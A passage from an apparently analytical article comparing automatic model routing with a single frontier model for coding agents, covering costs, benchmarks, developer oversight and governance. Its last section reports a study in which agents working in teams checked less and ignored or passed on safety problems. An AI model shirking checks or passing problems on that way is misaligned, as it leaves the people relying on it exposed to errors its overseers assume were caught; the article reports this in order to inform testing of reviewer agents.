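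The command-line test is weaker evidence because it had only 21 tasks. LiteLLM found that its router and Opus 5 each solved 16 of them, at total costs of $14.34 and $19.74, or $0.90 and $1.23 per solved task. A ten-point gap like Cloudflare's would amount to only about two tasks, so the test could easily miss it.

LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* also reports a comparison of answers on live traffic. The router's answers matched or beat those of the customer's existing model in 88.1% of 143 judged turns and were worse in the other 17. An agent that makes nine calls per request would get an average of about one worse answer per request if its work resembled this sample. Many such answers might do no harm, but one could cause errors in every later step.

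Academic work, such as Paul and Nandy's count of routine agent steps, gives some support for routing but doesn't settle the matter. *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say* (Eisele, 2026) describes two router designs, including RouteLLM, which learns from preference data when to use a stronger model and when a cheaper one will do. Eisele cautions that RouteLLM's reported savings apply to the benchmarks it used and don't guarantee savings on development work.

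SWE-Router, published in 2026, waits to choose until a cheap model has explored the software problem for a few turns. It then either lets that model continue or brings in a stronger one. The stronger model starts again from the original prompt, so the company pays for the exploration as well. In the earlier example, exploration that used 40% of a cheap attempt would cost two cents and add only 2% to the price of a frontier attempt. If the cheap model cost a third as much as the frontier model, the same exploration would add 13%.

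This design gives the router evidence that Foundry's router lacks. It suits problems whose difficulty becomes clear only after someone looks at the code.

### What would make automatic routing trustworthy

Eisele, who is running experiments on coding assistants at IBM, has mixed feelings about the word "automatic" in a model menu. He likes the idea of saving his budget for difficult tasks. But repeated explanations and corrections can use up that saving, along with his time. He sets three conditions for handing over the choice:

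- He can see which model the router picked and influence the decision.
- He can step in when an investigation gets stuck.
- He can compare what it costs to reach a change he is willing to accept.

His example is a Java service that creates duplicate orders after a timeout. Finding the retry setting may be easy, but establishing what happened after the receiving service saved an order is harder, and even a stronger model will need the right code and tools to do it. A developer who can see what the assistant read and which claims it checked can judge whether to give it more information or ask for a better model.

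Microsoft's tools largely meet the first condition, and HydraFusion partly meets the second. LiteLLM can move a request up one tier when the agent is stuck retrying. The cost of an acceptable change is harder to calculate because a company has to connect its model bills to its own record of accepted and rejected work.

Eisele also questions how well developers judge the models they use. He cites an experiment on novelty bias in which 48 people tried pairs of identical technologies, including chatbots, with one presented as old and the other as new. He also cites an earlier study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code overall but were more confident in its security. The novelty experiment involved brief use by the general public and the security study used an older model, so neither can measure the size of the bias among professional developers today. They are still good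 reasons to treat Cursor's satisfaction scores as evidence of what users like, and to check the code separately.

Gergely asked only a few developers about Copilot's Auto mode and heard little praise for it. At the time, Copilot's Pro plan lacked newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

### The case for one strong model

Prices of strong models can fall quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 at 20% less per token than Opus 5. The company claims that typical workloads cost about 40% less because the new model also uses fewer tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*).

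Agents benefit even more from Anthropic's less-noticed 60% cut in the price of reading cached text, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. If all its history were cached, the median call in Zhu and colleagues' data would cost about 7 cents with Opus 5 and 3.2 cents with Opus 5.5. A company could therefore save more than half by changing one model name, even without using fewer tokens, compared with the 30–50% that Cursor's three large customers saved with a router.

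A cheaper frontier model also means the small model stops saving money at a lower cost per failure. In the earlier example, a 40% cut in the frontier price lowers that break-even cost from $22.75 to $13.15, which is about nine minutes of an engineer's time.

However, a router can use Opus 5.5 too, and small models are also getting cheaper. GitHub's basic token price for Claude Fable 5.2 is still 80 times that of GPT-6 Luna. Price cuts for top models reduce what a company can save by routing, but they have not removed the incentive to route.

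The stronger argument for a single model is that it is easier to test. A company with five agents and one model has five combinations to check. If a router can choose among eight models for each agent, there are 40, and every new model adds five more. Kilo argues for using a router because rankings change as suppliers update their models and prices, but those changes will probably also require more testing.

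Running the router also takes work. Chris Clark, a co-founder of the model marketplace OpenRouter, told Goldman that operators of a production service must constantly monitor thousands of model endpoints (the addresses that serve models), respond quickly to outages and continually check data policies. He expects many newcomers to find this harder than they thought. As an established seller, he has an interest in making that argument, but the tasks he lists are real.

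A company that buys a router avoids much of this work but still has to test its own agents. LiteLLM reports that one production deployment saved 51.1%, or $12,249, over four months and 272,876 requests. That is about $3,060 a month, enough for 34 hours of engineering at $90 an hour. The deployment had more than 450 users, so it saved less than $7 per user per month. If each user spent $200 a month on tokens, the same percentage would save about $102 per user, and the upkeep would be easier to justify.

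Using one model also means depending on one supplier. Florian Douetteau, who runs the AI platform company Dataiku, told Goldman that restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable model had made customers reconsider that dependence. He recalled a technology chief at a very large company who learned late on a Friday that a model behind a critical process might be unavailable on Monday. A company can prepare for that by keeping one tested substitute ready, without sending everyday requests to a dozen models.

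### How many models companies run

Sellers' figures are weak evidence of how many models a typical company uses. Kilo says its developers run more than 500 models, but that is the total across its platform, and each customer might use two or three. Likewise, the size of a catalogue doesn't show how many of its models companies use regularly.

Kofman told Goldman most companies still send everything to the most powerful model. If he is right, fleets of models were not yet normal practice in August 2026. Matan Grinberg, chief executive of Factory, told Gergely that use of open models had risen steadily for six months. He guessed they were good enough for about 60% of coding work, measured by token spending. Both men sell routers, so they benefit if customers believe cheaper models are good enough.

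Useful adoption data would show what share of each company's calls goes to each model, and for how long. A company that sends 95% of its work to one model and occasionally tries ten others doesn't have a fleet in any practical sense.

A company that routes heavily may still have no task-specific models. In one of its tests, LiteLLM routed among Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, which are general models of different sizes. The Gemini test also used a range of general models, and Foundry's router pool consists mostly of them. These results support using a cheaper model where it is good enough, but they don't show whether a company does better with separate models for coding, security and customer service.

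Specialised models may become more common as routing develops. David Ward, Salesforce's chief architect, told Goldman that routers could eventually help decide whether a fine-tuned open-source model is good enough for a task. A company needs enough repeated work to justify the cost of training and testing such a model, so a large insurer is more likely to use one than a small firm with varied requests.

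### Management as infrastructure work

There is better evidence that companies need to manage AI use centrally. In a survey cited by Goldman, 62% of organisations said an unexpected AI expense had materially changed a business decision in the past year. Of those, a third had imposed an emergency spending freeze (roughly one in five of all organisations surveyed) and a quarter had delayed or cancelled an AI project (roughly one in six).

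Clark told Goldman that nobody had budgets in place when the use of agents began to grow rapidly. Suppliers have responded with shared controls. InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) highlighted agent identity, governance and cost controls across Microsoft's products, and Salesforce and Databricks are building routing into their platforms. Ward expects routers to help determine which company data an agent can access, which would make choosing a model part of access control.

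A company would need to do most of this work even if it used only one model. An agent running on Opus 5.5 alone can still overspend, delete a file or leak a customer record. A company that uses several models also has to approve each one, track its retirement date and retest its agents when the mix changes.

### Teams of agents are a separate question

A company may also run many agents that work together, but a team of agents can act less safely than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied this problem on software and consulting tasks and traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on.

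Group chats and criticism between agents did not reliably solve this. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having a coordinating agent issue a safety specification.

These findings concern the number of agents, not the number of models. Five agents can all run on Opus 5.5, and Foundry's router can switch one agent between five models. When the router switches models, the new model receives the same conversation and takes over the whole task, so there is no other agent to leave a problem to. The study is therefore not evidence that routing makes an agent less safe.

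It is more relevant to workflows like HydraFusion's, in which one model may check another's work. A company using such a workflow shouldn't assume the reviewer will catch the first model's mistakes. It could plant a few known errors in test tasks and count how many the reviewer reports.
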